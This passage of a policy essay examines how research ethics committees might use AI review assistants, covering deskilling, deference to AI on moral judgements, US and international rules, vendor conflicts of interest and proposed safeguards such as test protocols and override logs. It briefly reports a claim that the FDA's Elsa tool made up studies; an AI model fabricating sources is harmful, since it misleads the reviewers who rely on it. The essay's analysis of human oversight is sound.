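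A committee might also fail to notice a decline. The detection rate in Poland fell by about a fifth. If the reviewers in the table lost the same share of their skill, they would catch 55 flaws without the tool instead of 70. With the tool, and with everyone still reading carefully, the total would fall only from 94 to 91, which no office would notice. The loss would become obvious only when the tool failed or when a study arrived that was unlike anything in the tool's training data.

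So the third premise is plausible but unproven, and the case for it is stronger for staff and newcomers than for experienced specialists.

### How much judgement is there to lose?

The argument depends on committees exercising real judgement now, and some exercise very little. The reviewers in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* who wrote "no issues" may have thought hard, but their comments don't show it. Many boards also work from checklists, and Hosseini and colleagues accept that the quality of review varies within and between institutions.

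This weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because a member using a checklist still has to find the answers. Suppose one item is whether the sleep trial describes how staff will respond to falls. A member with a blank checklist has to look for the passage, and may notice that it gives the job to a nurse who works only in the daytime, although most of the expected falls are at night. Either member would tick the item, but one who reads "Yes, page 12" in a completed report may do so without seeing the problem.

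How much judgement a board could lose still depends heavily on how carefully it deliberates now. A board that spends four minutes on each protocol has little to lose, and even a mediocre report might give its members something to discuss. The loss could be much greater for a board that argues for an hour about whether to enrol people with memory problems. If so, a review assistant may do the least damage at the institutions most tempted to buy one, which are short of staff and behind schedule. A weak board may not learn from the tool, though. In Okumura and colleagues' study, only the stronger doctors got better at working without the AI.

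The best argument for assistance may be that reviewers' attention is scarce. Porsdam Mann and colleagues observe that reviewers often lack the conditions they need to do the work well. If a member has 30 minutes for a protocol and spends 10 of them checking that the visit schedule matches the consent form, a tool that does this reliably frees a third of the time for considering who will answer the phone at night. Making members compare schedules by hand to protect their judgement would be counterproductive, because they would have less time to exercise it.

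The time saved helps a member's judgement only if they spend it on the same protocol. A hospital that buys an AI assistant to clear a backlog will probably give each member 50% more protocols. Members would then have no extra time to judge each one, and they would have become used to relying on the tool.

A model can also produce questions that the board might not have thought of. Ding and colleagues' system, for example, produced one about what genetic tests could reveal about a child's father. Such questions give members more to think about than a verdict such as "risks acceptable", which gives them a reason to stop. Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic told Kusterbeck that an assistant could also confirm that reviewers have considered every applicable ethical framework, regulation and policy.

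Even good questions from an assistant can narrow a committee's discussion. If the assistant supplies six, the chair may build the agenda around them, and a member with a vague unease about the recruitment flyer may decide that it isn't worth mentioning. This seems a smaller danger than the assistant wrongly reporting that a protocol has no problems, since the members are at least discussing the study.

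Another possible benefit is consistency. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a board's decisions could make the board's judgements of risk less erratic over time, which researchers with similar studies would welcome. But some inconsistency arises because members weigh risk differently and different members are in the majority at different times. A tool that smoothed out these differences would make the board more predictable partly by making its decisions depend less on who its members are.

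### Should a committee defer to a model on ethics?

Seah goes further than the essay with Porsdam Mann and colleagues. That essay's usual defence of an assistant is that it handles routine matters and leaves people free for the difficult ones. Seah (2025), in *Should RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements?*, asks whether AI should help with the difficult ones too. The argument, from a conference talk about research ethics committees (RECs), runs as follows:

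- Committees ought to make appropriate ethical judgements.
- Making them requires moral expertise, which Seah defines as the specialised knowledge and skill to identify and weigh competing moral considerations.
- Most committees lack this expertise.
- There are good reasons to believe that certain kinds of generative AI will have more of it than most committees do.
- Committees should therefore use such AI to assist them in making ethical judgements.

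Seah supports the claim about expertise with cases in which ordinary moral intuition may not be enough, such as a country's first human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, or a study of vaping where vaping is illegal. A board of doctors, lawyers and lay people, most of whom have taken only a short online ethics course, might not know where to start. Seah sketches a system called AREXIS that would provide ethical analysis and recommendations during meetings, as members talk.

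Seah accepts the objection that a committee without ethicists should appoint some, and presents AI as a stopgap until it does. But a stopgap that works reasonably well gives a hospital less reason to pay for an ethicist, so it could last a long time. Seah responds similarly to the worry about deskilling, arguing that committees without moral expertise are already in a bad position. That is a fair reply about skills that members never had, but it doesn't address the loss to a member who would have developed some through years of difficult meetings.

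The claim that committees need moral expertise is also disputable. The Common Rule requires a scientist, a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution, but not an ethicist. Seah sees this as a gap, but it may also reflect a different idea of what a board is for. A retired bus driver who says of a consent form, "my mother would never get to page six", has made a useful ethical point without any training in weighing moral considerations. If the board's authority comes partly from including people like the participants, a system with excellent moral reasoning would still lack that part of it.

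Seah's reasons for expecting AI to have more expertise are mostly about design. A reliable system that can reason and has a comprehensive knowledge of ethics would arguably match a human expert, and the talk gives examples such as PeterSinger.AI, a chatbot based on the philosopher. This argument describes a system somebody could build, without measuring how well one would judge a protocol. Seah also points out that human members get tired and forget facts, and that most are clinicians who fit reviews around patients and teaching. That's true, and a current model can write a better analysis of a challenge trial than a tired surgeon can.

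The surgeon still has to decide whether to accept the analysis, and Seah has described why an IRB may struggle to do the same. Doctors who use clinical AI have the medical training to question its advice, Seah told Kusterbeck, but IRB members may lack the ethical training to question an ethics tool. This is a problem for Seah's argument, because the boards with the strongest reason to ask for help are the least able to tell when the help is bad. Seah suggests that such a board might defer somewhat to a model of proven accuracy. That could work for the technical parts of a review, where the model's accuracy can be tested. To test its value judgements, the board would first have to agree on the right answers, and if it could do that, it would need the tool less.

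Hosseini and colleagues would allow much less delegation. They hold that today's tools can't make value judgements rooted in empathy, culture and local standards, and that handing these over could amount to abandoning a moral responsibility. They also say that experts in each field should decide which tasks are too sensitive ever to delegate. Their claim about ability may soon be out of date as models improve, but their claim about responsibility would still apply, because a committee that delegates a value judgement has avoided making it even if the model judges well.

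Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that participants and the public might see a board's use of AI as a dishonest way of avoiding its duty, and that this could damage trust even if the reviews got better. They think safeguards can address this, such as training members to question the output and telling researchers and participants that the board uses AI.

All of them want people to make the final decision, but they disagree about what should happen before the vote. Suppose an assistant drafts this finding for the sleep trial: "The risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, because falls are infrequent and staff will monitor participants weekly." Porsdam Mann and colleagues would allow a tentative assessment like this as a starting point for the human review. Hosseini and colleagues would want members to reach their own view first, because even openly disclosed triage might influence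 them. If eight members read the sentence, find nothing wrong with it and vote to approve, people have made the final decision, but perhaps without anyone asking how many falls "infrequent" means.

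## What rules and working practices keep the decision with people?

US law, though written without AI in mind, keeps the vote on a full-board study with people. It does much less to protect the reading and discussion that come before the vote. Very little official guidance covers a committee's own use of AI, so most of the protection has to come from the committee's working practices.

### Who may vote, and who may decide alone?

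HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires an IRB to list its members by name, with their degrees, experience and any ties to the institution. Software can't meet that description, and a language model used in review is more like an outside expert, whom the board may consult but who may not vote.

A nine-member board needs at least five members at a meeting, including a nonscientist. With five present, three votes are enough to approve a study. If the only nonscientist leaves, the board can't vote again until one is present. *IRB Policy 3.2 Quorum* (2025), from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, sets out these rules. The Food and Drug Administration has the same quorum and voting rules, according to *Quorum* (2025), a UC San Diego training presentation.

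Hosseini and colleagues want the regulations to state that an AI system can't vote or count towards the quorum. This rule would be easy to add and would prevent an argument later. But it wouldn't stop three members who have read only an assistant's summary from approving the sleep trial with a valid vote, which is a more likely problem.

Smaller reviews involve fewer people in the decision. For an expedited study, the board's chair or an experienced member chosen by the chair can approve the research alone. For an exempt study, the Common Rule lists the categories but doesn't name who decides that a study fits one, so institutions set their own rules. UAMS's *Exempt Categories of Research* (2025) assigns the decision to a chair, an experienced reviewer or qualified staff, and bars the investigator and anyone with a conflict of interest from making it.

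The Common Rule does not seem to clearly prohibit software from deciding that a study is exempt, unless the study is in an exempt category that requires limited IRB review. An office that wants a person to make every exemption decision should say so in its own policy.

### What have the authorities said about AI?

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the Common Rule within the health department, doesn't appear to have issued guidance on boards' use of AI. Teachers College's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence with the IRB Recommendations from SACHRP* cites 2022 recommendations from OHRP's advisory committee, but these concern the review of studies that involve AI, not boards' own use of it. In Bioethics Today, Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb urge OHRP to issue guidance on AI in clinical research. WCG's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Ethical Review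 by IRBs* notes that boards have no federal regulations specific to AI.

AAHRPP, the accreditation body, has held a webinar on using AI to support reviews, Seah told Kusterbeck, but it doesn't appear to have published a standard. AAHRPP already requires accredited institutions to keep ethics review independent of their other units, according to NIH's *Upcoming Visit of the Association for Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs* (2026), and that requirement could apply to AI. A university's grants office wants studies to start quickly, so it shouldn't write a review assistant's instructions or decide which concerns the assistant may raise.

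The Health Research Authority (HRA), which coordinates research ethics committees in Britain, plans to clarify by 2028 what it expects when researchers use AI to write protocols, translate participant materials or produce lay summaries. Its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026) also covers training for committee members who review AI research, but does not address the members' own use of AI. Robinson has asked the minister for an assessment leading to clear guidance for both applicants and reviewers in animal research, because the field has no clear rules or norms on AI use.

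Australia's national guidance also concentrates on researchers. NHMRC's *Guide for assessing research involving AI* treats concerns about routine AI tools as research integrity issues for institutions to manage, so ethics reviews don't ordinarily need to consider these tools. Applicants who use AI in non-routine ways complete a questionnaire, according to Royal Melbourne Hospital's *Section 6 if your project involves the use of artificial intelligence*.

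In *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) accepts that a model could screen protocols as a first pass, but not that it should replace discussion among committee members or between members and researchers. WHO is especially worried about over-reliance in low- and middle-income countries where members are still building their skills. It also thinks some members probably use ordinary commercial chatbots already. If so, the lack of a policy doesn't keep AI out of a committee's work, and it leaves the committee with no control over where its submissions go.

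### Why does NIH ban what the FDA uses?

NIH has prohibited its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques since June 2023, when it issued *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023). Even asking a chatbot to correct the grammar of a draft critique breaches confidentiality, according to the University of Utah's *Guidance on the use of AI in research*. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeats the ban, and AAO-HNS's *CORE AI policy 2026* (2025), which covers grants for ear, nose and throat research, still treats it as in force.

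The main reason is that nobody can guarantee where the text goes. The National Science Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) likewise explains that the agency can't stop an outside AI tool from recording and sharing confidential information. NIH itself does use AI. Its uses rose from 82 to 124 in fiscal year 2025, though many were still pilots, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026).

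The FDA, by contrast, completed a pilot in 2025 in which AI assisted with its reviews of product applications, according to Hosseini and colleagues. Robinson's letter cites a July 2025 CNN report that the agency's tool, Elsa, was making up studies. An FDA official has since said that Elsa isn't guiding regulatory decisions, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

These policies conflict less than they seem to. NIH's reviewers are mostly outside scientists, who might paste an application into a personal account, while FDA reviewers are employees who can use a system the agency controls. An IRB member using a public chatbot at home is in much the same position as an NIH reviewer, and a staff member using the hospital's secure system is closer to an FDA reviewer.

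Newcastle University's *Ethics Guidance Note AI and Research Ethics* (2025) agrees with NIH and requires ethics reviewers to work manually, citing confidentiality and data protection. These are good reasons to ban public chatbots, but they become much weaker once a university has a secure system. A committee that wants its members to keep reading proposals should also adopt the European Research Council's reason, that reviewers have to understand the whole proposal. Otherwise, its ban may end once the university solves the privacy problem.

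Another US agency, ARPA-H, which funds ambitious health research, is taking a middle course. It will pilot secure language models to organise and summarise the short first-stage submissions in one programme, according to *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal*, a post on Granted AI's company blog.

### Who answers for a missed risk?

Suppose the safety file for the sleep drug includes a warning that the drug stays in the body longer in people with weak kidneys. The geriatrician's chatbot leaves this warning out of the protocol, and the board's assistant marks the risks section as complete. The board approves the trial, and a participant with weak kidneys falls and breaks a hip.

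The geriatrician is responsible for the protocol, even if someone else or a language model wrote it. San Diego State University, for example, requires the lead researcher to check any consent document that AI has written. The board is also responsible, as it was in Ellen Roche's case, because its members can't leave the required findings about risk to a tool.

To receive federal research money, an institution must itself assure the government in writing that it will comply with the Common Rule. If it uses an outside board, the two must document which responsibilities each will take on. Those documents should also cover AI tools, including who tests them and who tells the other party when a tool fails.

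The vendor is the hardest party to hold responsible under research rules, because the Common Rule puts duties on institutions and boards, not on the companies that sell them software. A claim against the vendor would depend mainly on the contract and general liability law. An institution should therefore ask for contract terms that require the vendor to report known failures and give notice before changing the underlying model. Without that notice, a board might unknowingly rely on a different model from the one it tested.

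Brian Earp, who worked on the Chat-IRB proposal, asked Kusterbeck who is ultimately responsible if the AI misses something important, and did not claim to have an answer. WHO advises committees to ask a lawyer who doesn't work for the vendor, before they buy a model, whether they would face legal risk if they relied on it and it missed a serious concern.

### When the reviewer also sells the tool

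Commercial boards already have a reason to work quickly because they earn fees, and AI can strengthen that reason by making each review cheaper. A company that also sells its review software has a reason not to report the tool's mistakes honestly, because doing so could cost it sales. Seah expects commercial boards to be among the first to use generative AI in reviews because they have the money to build it.

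The Common Rule's conflict-of-interest provision applies to board members, and the membership list must show whether any of them owns stock in the institution or is a paid consultant to it. The Common Rule has no similar requirement for the board's software. WHO wants governments to make sure that privately funded committees exercise independent judgement, which could include checking who tested the committees' AI tools.

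The paper by Hosseini and colleagues, the leading call for guidance, has a similar conflict of interest. Of the seven people who wrote it, Daniel Eisenman and James Riddle work for the commercial board Advarra, and Nichelle Cobb works for AAHRPP. Advarra has promoted the paper on its website. The conclusion that people must make the final decision suits a company that sells review by people. But the paper also favours tools that a university or similar organisation has validated and hosts itself over off-the-shelf ones, which doesn't obviously help a company that might want to sell commercial tools.

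A reader can assess the paper's arguments directly, whoever made them. The conflict of interest matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as a vendor's error rate. A board should ask to run its own old protocols through the tool before it believes that figure.

### How CHI 2027 divides the work

CHI, a conference on how people use computers, received 6,730 complete submissions for its 2026 conference. It has published an unusually detailed plan for using AI in its review of papers. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools: one checks that submissions are complete, another matches papers with reviewers, a third helps to identify papers for rejection without full review, and a fourth produces a report against a set of criteria. The organisers won't use the report tool in the 2027 peer review.

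According to CHI 2027, no AI system decides whether to accept or reject a paper. A tool flags possible early rejections, and the people who run the review check each flagged paper and decide. Cox and colleagues recognise that a "human in the loop" isn't enough. For each tool, they aim to explain what it does and doesn't do, where human judgement enters, how they tested it, and its known limits. They have also promised to report the results after the conference.

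An oversight committee could copy this almost unchanged. Matching protocols to members is a particularly good idea. For example, a tool could identify that the sleep trial involves kidney function and suggest sending it to a member who knows about kidneys. A bad match wastes some time, but the suggestion doesn't include an opinion on the trial.

The comparison is weaker for early rejection. If CHI wrongly rejects a paper, the researchers can submit it to another conference. If the tool fails to flag a bad paper, reviewers still read it, and the worst result is usually a bad publication. For an oversight committee, the dangerous mistake is approving a study that could injure someone, so the committee should never shorten its review because a tool flagged no problems.

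### Seven working practices

Nobody appears to have tested any of the following practices in a trial with an oversight committee. Some have been used elsewhere, which shows they are workable but not that they protect participants.

| Practice | Failure it could prevent | Cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members record a view before seeing AI output | One summary steers everyone | Little reading time saved | Only proposed |
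| AI checks after human review | Problems the members overlooked go unnoticed | Late questions may delay approval | Peer reviewers have used a similar tool; only proposed for committees |
| The tool asks questions and gives no verdict | "No concerns" ends the discussion | Members must find the answers | A conference has used AI reviews without scores |
| Staff insert test protocols with known flaws | Members stop checking and nobody notices | Members' time | Airport security uses test images; only proposed for committees |
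| A random sample gets review without AI | The tool's influence stays hidden | The sample loses the tool's help | A grant funder ran its tool in the background for a year |
| Staff log overrides | Nobody knows whether members ever disagree with the tool | Paperwork and defensive decisions | Only proposed |
| Applicants and committees disclose AI use | Readers mistake generated text for a person's own thinking | Honest users may face more scrutiny | Some boards ask applicants; nobody has measured the effect |

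Running the tool last works best when members also record their own views first. Otherwise, a busy member can skim the protocol and wait for the AI report before starting to think. To make this harder, the office could ask each member for a short note with their main concerns and a provisional vote, and release the tool's output only after receiving it. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, an AI tool gave reviewers suggestions after they had written their reviews, which shows that this order is practical on a large scale, though not that those reviewers made better decisions.

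The largest trial of an AI review tool that gives no verdict took place at the AAAI-26 conference on AI. The plan allowed AI reviews but no AI scores, no automated decisions and no cut in the number of human reviewers, according to CSPaper's *AAAI First to Pilots AI-Assisted Peer Review, Stirring Global Academia*. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026) reports that the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, and that authors and committee members found the reviews useful when surveyed. The survey doesn't show whether people still thought for themselves after reading the AI reviews, which is the question that matters to an IRB.

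Questions can also contain opinions, even after the score is removed. "Have the researchers justified their excellent safety plan?" includes a verdict on the plan. A better question would be "Who will respond if a participant falls at 3 a.m., and where does the protocol say so?"

**How many test protocols are enough?** A board could learn a lot from test protocols, but not quickly. If members catch 7 of 10 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 35% to 93%, which is too wide to be of much use. If they catch 70 of 100, it runs from 60% to 79%, but reaching 100 at one test a month would take more than eight years. Tests also take time that some boards don't have. The board in the earlier example can review 50 protocols a month and receives 49, so one test a month would use all its spare capacity.

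Boards could pool their results, or staff could try a simpler test that needs no extra protocol. When the assistant correctly flags a problem in a real protocol, a staff member could remove that flag from the report and see whether anyone raises the problem. This would show the committee whether its members still find problems that the tool misses. The staff member must restore the flag before the vote, and a second person should check that it has been restored.

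Reviewing a random sample of protocols without AI can reveal the tool's more common effects, such as members raising fewer concerns or choosing a lower level of review when they have seen an AI report, but the sample will contain too few seriously flawed protocols to show how well the tool finds rare dangers. If the IRB in the earlier example, with 10 seriously flawed protocols among 200, reviews 20 at random, the sample will contain only one flawed protocol on average, and there is about a one in three chance that it will contain none.

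Override logs are easy to misread. At the same IRB, 19 of the tool's 27 flags were false alarms, so careful members should have dismissed about that many. A log with only three dismissals would suggest that they were accepting almost every flag. But members can't log a concern that never occurred to them, so the log would contain nothing about the two flawed protocols that the tool cleared.

A log may also make members afraid to dismiss the tool's warnings. If a participant is injured, a lawyer could ask why a member dismissed a warning, and members who know this may start to demand changes in response to every one. The office can reduce this pressure by asking for a one-sentence explanation and by treating reasoned dismissals as a normal part of the work.

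Disclosure helps most when it is specific. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that applicants could upload the AI output with the application, perhaps only when the tool did more than define terms, check grammar or improve readability. A board could then see whether the geriatrician added the plan for falls or accepted it from a chatbot. Thomas Harter, the IRB chair, told Kusterbeck that a board that detects AI writing should ask the team either to rewrite the text or to disclose where they used AI. A rewrite is the worse choice if it only hides the tool's style. Asking the researcher to explain the plan without notes would be better.

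Committees should also disclose their own use of language models, so that researchers can challenge a mistaken comment. Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* suggests that an AI expert could help a board decide whether, when and how to use these tools. The expert could join the board or advise it from outside, but shouldn't have a financial interest in the tools.

### One trial and one survey

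The sleep trial justifies nearly all of these precautions. A week before the meeting, three members read the full protocol and send in their concerns. The assistant then compares the protocol with the consent form and the drug's safety file, and flags that the protocol doesn't mention kidney disease. The pharmacist investigates, the geriatrician answers, and the board discusses whether to exclude people who have it or give them a lower dose. The minutes record the reason for the choice. These steps might add 40 minutes to a review that already takes several hours.

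Suppose a doctoral student wants to survey 300 nurses about sleep and night shifts. The application describes the survey as anonymous, but the questionnaire asks for each nurse's ward, age and job title, and whether they have ever fallen asleep on duty. On a small ward, those details could identify a nurse, who could lose their job over the answer. A staff member who relied on the application's description could easily classify the survey as exempt in ten minutes, but it could qualify only after a limited IRB review of how the student will protect the nurses' privacy.

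Running the tool first makes sense here. It can compare every question with the exemption criteria and check whether ward, age and job title together could identify a nurse. The staff member then looks at the questionnaire and decides. Asking three members to record independent views would add little, because the main problem is a specific fact that one person can check.

Applying the trial's rules to every survey would also take a lot of time. In every 100 reviews at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, forty extra minutes per study would add two hours for the 3 full-board studies and almost 45 hours for the 67 exempt ones. The office could instead use a small part of that time for test surveys. Reviewing 100 of them, at five minutes each, would take staff a little over eight hours and give a fairly precise estimate of how often they miss a problem.

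The survey still needs one strict rule, because there may be no other reviewer to catch a mistake after an exempt decision. The tool may recommend a more thorough review than the staff member had planned, but only a person may decide that a study needs less. If the student removes the job title question and groups ages into ten-year bands, the staff member can reconsider whether anyone could identify a nurse.
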